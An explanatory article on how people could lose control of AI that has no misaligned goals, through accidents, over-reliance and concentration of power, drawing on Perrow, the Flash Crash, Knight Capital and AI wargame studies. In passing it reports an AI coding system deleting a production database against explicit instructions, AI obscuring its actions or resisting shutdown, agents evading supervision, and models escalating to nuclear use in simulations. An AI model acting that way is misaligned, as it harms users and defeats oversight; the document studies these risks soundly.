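# Losing human control of AI that has no misaligned goals: accidents, over-reliance and concentration of power

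## What it means to lose control of AI that does as it is told

In AI safety, "loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they use. Most writing on the subject concerns AI with misaligned goals, which pursues aims its operators never intended and may resist their attempts to change it. Some researchers argue that people could lose control of highly capable AI even if every system kept trying to do what its operator wanted. An accident could spread too fast for anyone to intervene, people and institutions could rely on AI until they can neither steer it nor do without it, or AI could let a few people run a government or an economy without everyone else's cooperation. Sceptics doubt that these dangers form a separate risk, and many of them expect ordinary institutions to cope. Part of the disagreement arises because authors define "control" and its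 loss quite differently.

### Control of a machine and control of one's affairs

In the narrow sense, control means control over the AI system itself. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. An operator who can retrain a model, withdraw its permissions or cut its power has control in this sense.

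In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think this leaves out most of what people care about. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody can control whether they win a fair lottery, because that depends on luck, and humanity does not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. The party in control may be a person, a company, a government or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. Its "system" is whatever it uses to reach its goals, which can include staff and rules as well as machines.

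Being in control, then, has four requirements. The first is the ability to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. A traveller who will not leave a blocked road misses the flight and perhaps the holiday. The second is a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes and then senses again, as a thermostat does. The third is enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the system, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby named "requisite variety" in 1956. A weak heater fails in a blizzard even with a good thermostat, and so does a strong heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. The fourth is that the goals of the system's parts must fit the goals of the whole. If a delivery company pays a bonus for every parcel scanned at the right address, and a driver scans each parcel and then keeps it, the company is not in control even though the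 driver is.

Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) = yes when system s can reliably achieve goal g. A party controls g if it has such a system available. It can control g without controlling h, even when h is a sub-goal of g. For example, a company whose truck has skidded off the road has lost control of that truck, but it can still deliver the goods with another one. So the statement that "humans have lost control" is incomplete without specifying which humans, and at what level of their goals.

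People can lose control without any AI gaining it, because none of the four requirements involves a rival. For example, AI makes evidence easy to fake, but checking it still takes a lot of work. A court that receives enough fakes can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, even though its judges are as able as before and no AI has acquired their powers. Institutions can also reduce their own capacity. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It cut its workforce and later admitted that it had gone too far, but it could recover by hiring again because there were still people to hire.

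The definition is so broad that even a broken thermostat or a coma counts as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time. This fits ordinary life, but anyone worried about catastrophe also needs a threshold for how severe the loss must be.

### Where the official definitions draw the line

In the most widely used definition, from Bengio and colleagues, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". The same volume's glossary still uses an older wording, "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording includes cases in which recovery is possible but extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording because it limits the term to catastrophic or existential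 cases, which need different handling from everyday failures.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI behaves in ways that undermine oversight, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to systems that don't resist oversight but are too opaque, complex or fast for it to be meaningful, or they stop checking because they trust the results and nobody requires them to check. Competition can push a company or government to delegate more than it would otherwise choose. The report noted that the passive form had received "particularly limited study".

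The active form of loss of control corresponds only roughly to misaligned AI, and the passive form only roughly to obedient AI. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that a person could instruct a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. Such a system would work against oversight because it was told to.

The 2026 edition narrows the subject. According to a footnote, its loss-of-control chapter covers only the active form, while a chapter on human autonomy partly covers scenarios resembling the passive one. The autonomy chapter deals mostly with how AI use affects individuals' skills, judgement and emotional dependence on chatbots. It calls the possibility that such effects add up across society "highly speculative". The loss-of-control chapter attributes its scenarios to three factors, which are sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use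 them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. An AI system that does what its operator wants lacks the propensity unless the operator has asked for harm, so this framework excludes obedient AI almost by definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, similarly describes the passive form and acknowledges that people could lose control of AI that does not seek power, but then covers only AI that does. Neither choice of scope is evidence about how likely the excluded cases are.

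The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control differently from the Safety Report, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The loss does not have to last. Possible sources listed in the code include misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that existing incidents arguably fit this definition already. They mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The Safety Report's definition would exclude that incident because people regained control easily.

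In another respect the EU wording is narrower, because it covers only people's control over a model. An institution might be able to switch off its AI at any time but unable to function without it. Read literally, this is not a loss of control under the code, but under the definition that Chin and colleagues use, the institution's dependence is a serious problem.

An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and Stix and colleagues responded to the same muddle by grading it. They use two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Three degrees result:

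- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard case.

To set the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They plotted the damage on a logarithmic scale from 0 (one dollar) to 100 ($550 trillion). Deviation ends at about 62, or roughly $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks.

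The grading is useful for sudden events but much less useful for slow ones. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, so both axes of their chart measure the same thing. They also excluded human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". Money would be a poor measure of disempowerment anyway, because an economy could grow quickly while most people lost their say in how it runs.

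### Misaligned with whom?

The word "misaligned" also has more than one meaning. The Safety Report's glossary applies it to AI whose tendencies conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If society counts, then AI that faithfully serves a ruthless company is misaligned, and few cases remain of losing control without misalignment. "Misaligned goals" therefore needs a narrower meaning here, namely aims of an AI system that conflict with what its own operator intends. An AI system that tries to do what its operator wants has "intent alignment", which some authors call single-single alignment because it involves one system and one operator.

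Intent alignment does not ensure that the operator serves anyone else. A company may want profit at its customers' expense, and a ministry may want a smaller budget. Competition may also drive several organisations to a result that none of them would have chosen. AI that carries out instructions well makes each of these organisations better at what it was already doing. People disagree about whether obedient AI would nonetheless be enough to keep humans in control.

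A Dutch scandal shows how hard it can be to say which level failed. Between 2013 and 2019, authorities in the Netherlands used AI to flag "high-risk" benefits applicants, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. Chin and colleagues class this as a misaligned AI system because it presumably selected people by features related to nationality and income patterns, which was not the intended goal. But one could equally say that the system gave officials the list of suspicious applicants they asked for, and that the fault lay in the request and in how they used the list. Which reading is right depends on what the authorities intended, and institutions seldom have one clear intention.

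The idea that AI can cause harm without a rogue system or a malicious person owes much to Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who objected in 2019 to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it. They added a third category, structure, for the ways a technology changes the incentives and choices of everyone around it. Chin and colleagues describe a more recent division into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, in which loss of control sits close to misalignment. Because "misalignment" has replaced "accident" in this division, there is no obvious place for accidents with a system that does as it is told.

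### One benefits agency, four losses

A national benefits agency could hand its eligibility decisions to an AI system that applies the rules officials give it, hides nothing from them and stops when they tell it to. People could still lose control in four ways, losing something different in each.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over you. A basketball coach who directs a consenting team has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation means losing the power to build a good life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defines these terms for a takeover by AI and sets aside two other routes to disempowerment, in which people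 use AI to seize power or the world grows too complex for humans to steer. The terms are still useful for those routes, though disenfranchisement needs some adjustment.

In the first case, a technician loads a faulty update one night, a new table of income limits with a blank column. The system reads every limit as zero, classifies nearly all claimants as earning too much, and stops their payments by morning. This is a pure malfunction, a failure that does not come from misaligned goals. Claimants lose control of their rent and groceries within hours, which is incapacitation in Bales's sense. The agency loses control of its main task, and nobody gains anything. If staff restore the old table by lunchtime, the episode is a deviation on Apollo's scale. It becomes a bounded loss of control only if the fault spreads or persists until the damage reaches national scale.

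How long it persists depends on how much the staff rely on the system. Caseworkers check its decisions carefully for the first year, but they find few errors and begin to check less. Over a decade the experienced ones retire, and their successors have never judged a case from the file. The agency loses the capacity to do its own work, and claimants no longer have an official who can hear and understand an appeal. The system's supplier gains some bargaining power, and the system makes more of the decisions without having sought to. The loss is gradual and becomes apparent when the next bad update arrives and nobody can process claims by hand, so a fault that would once have disrupted work for a morning now does so for months. The agency can still switch the system off, but doing so would stop the payments.

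The next change reaches beyond the agency to the state that runs it. The state has always needed its citizens to work as clerks, pay taxes, fill in forms honestly and accept the result. Suppose that AI does the clerical work and most revenue comes from highly automated companies instead of from wages. Ministers now risk much less by ignoring claimants. The rules get a little stricter each year, all of them lawful, and the AI applies them exactly. Citizens lose influence over an institution that exists to serve them, perhaps over decades, or sooner if automation moves quickly. Some companies and budget offices do well, but it is hard to name an overall winner, and the outcome can happen without anyone planning it or being able to reverse it alone. This is gradual disempowerment. When it spreads across the economy and the state, it comes close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, except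 that no AI has seized power.

In the last version, a minister gains control. The minister wants to cut off payments in a region that voted for the opposition. In the old agency, hundreds of clerks would have had to carry out the order, and some of them would have refused, stalled or called a newspaper. Replacing the clerks took years, but the minister can now stop the payments in an afternoon with one instruction to the AI. Claimants lose control to the minister, as do the parliament and the courts if they cannot act in time. Bales's account of domination, which draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, holds that having power over others means being able to control them, whether or not anyone uses that ability. On that view, the minister dominates the claimants from the day the last clerk who could refuse has left, even without ever giving the order.

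Humanity as a whole is not disenfranchised here in Bales's sense, because a human being still decides. The case doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition either, because the AI is firmly under someone's control. A definition that covers both the minister and the faulty update has to include AI that is outside most people's control, even if someone controls it.

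## The case that accidents could put AI beyond human control

The faulty update at the benefits agency was an ordinary mistake, and a second technician might have caught it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will turn ordinary mistakes into disasters however careful their staff are. He called these disasters "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. If he was right, and if AI makes such designs more common, people could lose control of important systems even if no AI involved had misaligned goals.

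### Why care may not be enough

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the signal to close it had been sent. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the operators cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments seemed to show too much water.

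None of these faults was serious by itself. The trouble came from what Perrow called complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. A stoppage on an assembly line shows up at the next station, but the effects of a fault in a reactor may show up somewhere that seems unrelated. Testing can't rule this out, because the number of possible combinations of faults grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of simultaneous failures and 161,700 possible triples.

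Complex interactions are tolerable if people have time to work out what is going on. A university is complex, but when a lecturer falls ill, the class can wait a week. Perrow called a system tightly coupled when one step follows another so quickly that there is little time or slack to intervene. A system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will sometimes produce a fault that nobody understands until it has spread.

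In Perrow's view, better management only partly helps, because complex interaction requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires them to carry out drilled procedures at once. Adding safety devices can also create problems, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added late in the design as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

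Critics have questioned whether Three Mile Island, Perrow's own example, fits his theory. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out in 2001 that a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and that operators there had also misread the situation. The manufacturer's engineers knew of the danger, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. On this reading, the meltdown resulted from a failure to pass on known information, which an organisation can fix. AI raises the same question of whether accidents are unavoidable or result from bad management.

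### From reactors to AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents". He argued that even narrow AI applications are often opaque parts of networks that operate in complex or competitive surroundings, so their failures can spread quickly and be hard to contain, or even to notice in time. Nobody designed the interactions inside a neural network, so its maker cannot list them.

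AI systems are opaque, at least for now, but how tightly coupled they are depends largely on how people use them. There is plenty of slack when an AI system drafts a letter for a clerk to sign, but almost none when the same system sends out payments by itself. So AI isn't automatically one of Perrow's dangerous systems, though companies that want the full benefit of its speed have a reason to use it in tightly coupled ways.

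*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies to AI a hazard analysis method used in aviation and other safety-critical industries. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. The analyst models who controls what, then asks how each control action could go wrong. An action might be missing when needed, taken when not needed, mistimed, or too long or too short. With AI, errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to avoid because people and machines work at such different speeds. If events move faster than a person can react, the person has to act on a prediction, and predictions about a complex AI system may be poor.

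The method also covers losses in which every component works properly. For example, two hospitals might each have a purchasing system that orders extra stock of a drug whenever regional supplies fall. Both systems follow their rules, but each order reduces the supply and prompts the other system to buy more, until the warehouse is empty. But the December 2025 paper leaves interactions between separate AI systems for later work, so it doesn't analyse the cases that most resemble Perrow's. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed the method, thinks designers can prevent many of the accidents that Perrow considered unavoidable.

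Stix and colleagues go further than Maas. They expect commercial and military pressure to give AI ever more access and authority, until society enters a "state of vulnerability". In that state, an AI system has, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, but it could also be a pure malfunction, such as a software error. They give the example of a fault in older GPT models, which responded to a question about one very rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute".

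Even if researchers solved alignment completely, a malfunction could still trigger a loss of control. People usually discover a malfunction only when it happens, so nobody can prove in advance that a system will never have one. Each new model, tool or permission also changes the risk. Stix and colleagues conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" and that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually end in loss of control.

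Whether a disastrous malfunction eventually happens depends on how the odds change over time. If the chance stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 5%. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year as engineers learn, the total stays below 2%, however long people wait. So even if the risk can't be avoided, the disaster may probably never happen. Stix and colleagues don't estimate these odds, but they think testing, monitoring, limits on permissions and emergency plans could hold off disaster indefinitely.

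In this argument, a state of vulnerability is one in which a trigger is enough to cause loss of control, so the definition already contains much of the conclusion. It is still unclear whether a malfunction alone could ever be enough. A garbled answer about a strange word is far less serious than an irreversible loss of control. An AI system with its own aims can look for ways around obstacles, while a malfunction only repeats the same error.

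### Two accidents in the stock market

Incidents in which AI agents pursued aims of their own, for instance by evading supervision against their operators' wishes, are evidence about misaligned goals, not about this route to losing control. The best-documented accidents in systems without misaligned goals involve older and much simpler trading software, and regulators have examined those accidents almost second by second.

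At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are a popular way of betting on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading, without regard to price or time, according to the official findings released with the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). That is sensible in a calm market, where heavy trading means plenty of buyers, but trading is also heavy in a panic. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to one another, and the extra volume led the program to sell faster.

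In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price fell 5.1%. By 2:45:28 the offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

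The pause covered only that exchange. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. People now call the episode the Flash Crash.

Its cause is still disputed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade, and found that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at a given price just before the price moved. CME Group noted that the fund's sale made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. Years later a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, which American prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. Several programs and people, each with limited aims, had produced something that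 none of them intended, much like the accidents Perrow described.

Knight Capital's accident fits his theory less well. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and on 1 August 2012 its software lost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the securities regulator's order against the firm, traces the error back nine years:

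- **2003:** Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- **2005:** Programmers moved the counter that told the function to stop once it had filled an order. Nobody tested the function again.
- **Late July 2012:** Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
- **1 August, from 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
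- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%. While looking for the cause, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too.

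The failed repair is a good example of complex interaction, since the people who knew the system best made things worse by doing something reasonable. But most of what happened suggests poor management. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data by mistake. It fixed that error without asking what else could go wrong.

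### When everyone has the same fault

Knight's error stayed largely within one firm because other brokers used different software. AI could remove that protection. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is practically zero. If all ten hospitals use the same model and the fault lies in that model, the chance is 1% a day, or about three or four times a year.

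Whether the ten hospitals use separate systems or share one model, they average one hospital failure every ten days. Separate systems spread these failures over more days, with at least one hospital failing on about 9.6% of days, but the others can usually take its patients. When a shared model fails, all ten hospitals fail together and there is nowhere to send patients. Even if only a tenth of each hospital's faults come from a common component, all ten will fail together about once every thousand days.

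Sharing a model also undermines the most obvious safeguard, having one system check another, because both may make the same mistake. The first *International AI Safety Report* warned in 2025 that when critical sectors depend on a few general-purpose systems, a single flaw could disrupt many organisations at once. A similar failure happened with ordinary software on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

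In November 2026, a run of outages led many people to suspect something similar. Within about a week, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to ground flights across the United States. But the US government saw "zero" sign of a common cause or of malicious attackers, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. With so many large systems in use, several will sometimes fail in the same week by coincidence.

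AI may still have contributed indirectly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI tools are finding security flaws quickly, and organisations are rushing to install patches before hackers can exploit them. Rushed patches can themselves cause failures, and the US director of national intelligence blamed one for the outage at the National Security Agency. In these cases AI is a reason for haste, which is different from a fault in a model that everyone shares.

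### A war that nobody ordered

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applied the lesson of the Flash Crash to war in Foreign Policy (2018). He warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another so quickly that an accident grows into a conflict before anyone can intervene. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones that are authorised to return fire. One drone misreads a sensor and shoots. The other side's drones shoot back within a second, and each exchange draws in more of them. By the time the commanders see the first reports, the navies are fighting a battle that neither government ordered, even though every drone except the first worked as intended.

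Stock market regulators responded to flash crashes with circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too fast. Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent. An exchange can stop all traders at once, but in a war nobody operates both sides' weapons. A navy that paused its own drones would leave them exposed if the other side didn't do the same. Rivals also keep their software secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the two systems will interact.

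Military competition makes this harder to fix. The think tank CNAS (2021) observed that armed forces generally pursue new technology because they don't want to field inferior weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre said he doesn't believe an AI arms race is under way. But he thinks competition could speed up warfare at the expense of human control, and that countries that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing.

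But even rivals share an interest in avoiding an accidental war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and suggests further talks and agreements, for instance on human involvement in early-warning systems. The 2024 agreement doesn't cover conventional forces such as the drones in the strait.

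Several experiments have tested how language models behave when in command. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns, with actions ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack. They tested five models in games that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

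In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes 21 nuclear crises he simulated with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. In 86% of the games, an accident took at least one action further than the model had chosen.

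Such results are hard to interpret without a human comparison, because the game itself might encourage aggression. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to teams simulated by a language model. The simulated teams' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and depended heavily on how the researchers set up the scenario.

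These experiments cast doubt on the idea that a capable AI system would recognise a runaway conflict and calm it down. They don't simulate a flash war, because their turns are slow and the models choose most of the escalation themselves. They also provide little evidence about how likely such a conflict is, which depends far more on what governments allow their systems to do without human approval.

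### Do accidents end by themselves?

The main objection to this argument is that accidents end and people regain control. The Flash Crash lasted 36 minutes and Knight's runaway orders lasted 45. Regulators and exchanges had the same powers the day after each event as the day before. Knight's loss was about a third of the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues class an event as more than a deviation.

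An accident has no aim, so unlike a hostile AI system, it doesn't hide or adapt when people try to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its emergency plans on this difference. A hostile system would work against every countermeasure, so the response has to escalate step by step. An accidental runaway should stop once someone breaks the connections that sustain it, so the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers installed in advance. The simplest is a kill switch on a single system. In the worst cases, several countries would shut down systems together and cut network links across borders.

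Circuit breakers also meet Perrow's objection better than most safety devices do, because they work even if nobody understands the fault. In May 2010 the exchange's software had no way to identify why prices were falling, but stopping trading for five seconds was enough to halt the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of such short pauses. But a breaker needs something to measure, such as the price in a market, and AI agents that write code, order supplies and answer customers have no single number that shows when things are going wrong. The breaker also has to cover everything that can spread the fault, which the one in Chicago did not.

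A second answer to Perrow comes from research on organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. On a carrier, young crews land jets on a crowded, moving deck, day and night. The researchers found that these organisations trained constantly, had backups for important tasks, rewarded people who reported their own mistakes, and had leaders who put safety first. The researchers also found that the organisations had a way around Perrow's dilemma about authority. Orders normally come from the top, but in an emergency the decision passes to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Their view became known as high-reliability theory.

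The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour high reliability theory. But Sagan found a long list of near misses, including some caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory was the stronger one. Still, the pilots stayed on the ground because there were a few minutes in which a person could act.

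High reliability may not carry over well to AI. Aircraft carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while AI companies replace their models every few months. A backup that runs the same model may fail along with the original, and human monitors tend to trust automated advice too much. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* also warns that organisations relax their safety rules after a period without accidents, even if they have only been lucky. High reliability may still be possible, but an AI company would probably have to update its models less often and give AI less authority than it could handle when performing well.

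Those who still worry about accidents have three replies to the objection. One is that a short accident may do permanent harm. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled the trades at the most absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, call uncontrolled global war one of the oldest scenarios of total disaster. This reply is strong for weapons but weak for most other uses of AI. It also describes a catastrophe more than a loss of control, unless the damage leaves people unable to govern themselves.

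Another reply is that an accident could set off one of the other routes to losing control. In a small example, Knight needed $400 million from outside investors within days of its accident, and it merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following year. A government might claim emergency powers after a disaster, or hand its defences to faster machines because its officers had reacted too slowly. This is plausible but speculative, and the Flash Crash led to the opposite result, as American regulators added a safeguard by introducing trading pauses for individual shares.

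Some systems may also become too important to switch off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that stopping an AI system could itself be a disaster, because cutting its power supply would also cut power to medical equipment that keeps people alive. Officials who know this may hesitate, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists this unwillingness among the ways control fails. A market can close for an afternoon without much harm, but a hospital network or payments system can safely switch off its AI only if staff can carry on without it until someone finds the fault.

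## The case that people will rely on AI until they cannot steer it

Staff may become unable to do their work without an AI system even if it never has a serious accident. The argument starts with an organisation sensibly letting AI make decisions because it is faster than people and usually right. Checking its work then looks wasteful, so staff check less and lose practice. Experienced employees leave, and the organisation neither replaces them nor records how they did the work. Eventually, switching the AI off would cause more disruption than anyone is willing to accept.

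Over-reliance often means trusting a system more than its reliability justifies. It can also mean depending on a system so heavily that people couldn't do without it, even when their trust in it is justified. Better AI therefore doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse. But people won't necessarily become dependent on AI as it improves, and they won't necessarily lose the ability to steer it if they do.

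### How much people already delegate

AI companies get the best models first, so their own work is an early case of heavy delegation. Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that its developer, Anthropic, added to its codebase before February 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was over 90% in September, according to the company's October filing for a stock market listing, cited in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

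The share of code written by AI is a crude measure of how much people delegate. The filing doesn't define a contribution, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. People also still choose what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

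Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which roughly means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic also delegated much of the measuring to Claude. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated they were.

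Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them.

Delegating a task doesn't by itself mean losing control of it. Managers delegate most of what their departments do, and they stay in control as long as they can tell good work from bad and find someone else to do the task. Delegation becomes dangerous only if people also stop checking the work or can no longer check it.

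### Why checking comes to look wasteful

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a reviewer needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 500 staff hours a day, or about 67 people working seven and a half hours each. The agency's old AI system gets 5% of decisions wrong, and a better one gets 1% wrong. Reviewers who often find errors stay alert and catch 80% of them, while reviewers who seldom find any relax and catch 20%. All the numbers are illustrative.

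| | Errors a day | Errors caught | Errors left | Staff hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, alert reviewers | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Better system, alert reviewers | 100 | 80 | 20 | 6.25 |
| Better system, relaxed reviewers | 100 | 20 | 80 | 25 |
| Better system, no review | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |

Even with less alert reviewers, the agency leaves fewer errors uncorrected than it used to. It could abolish review and still leave no more errors uncorrected than it did with the old system and 67 alert reviewers. A manager who needs to save money would find it hard to justify keeping the review team.

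That reasoning holds only while the new system stays as accurate as it is now. If a faulty update pushes the error rate back up to 5%, the relaxed reviewers miss 400 errors a day, four times as many as alert ones would. The agency still leaves fewer errors uncorrected on average than under the old arrangement, unless more than one day in 16 is this bad. Relaxing may therefore be reasonable when errors are small and easy to put right later, but it is too risky when a single day's errors can do lasting damage.

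The agency could also check a random sample of 500 decisions, which would take only 25 staff hours. Alert reviewers would find about four errors in the sample on a normal day and about 20 on a bad one, so they would soon notice that something had changed. Sampling weakens the argument considerably, but it works only if reviewers stay alert and can recognise errors.

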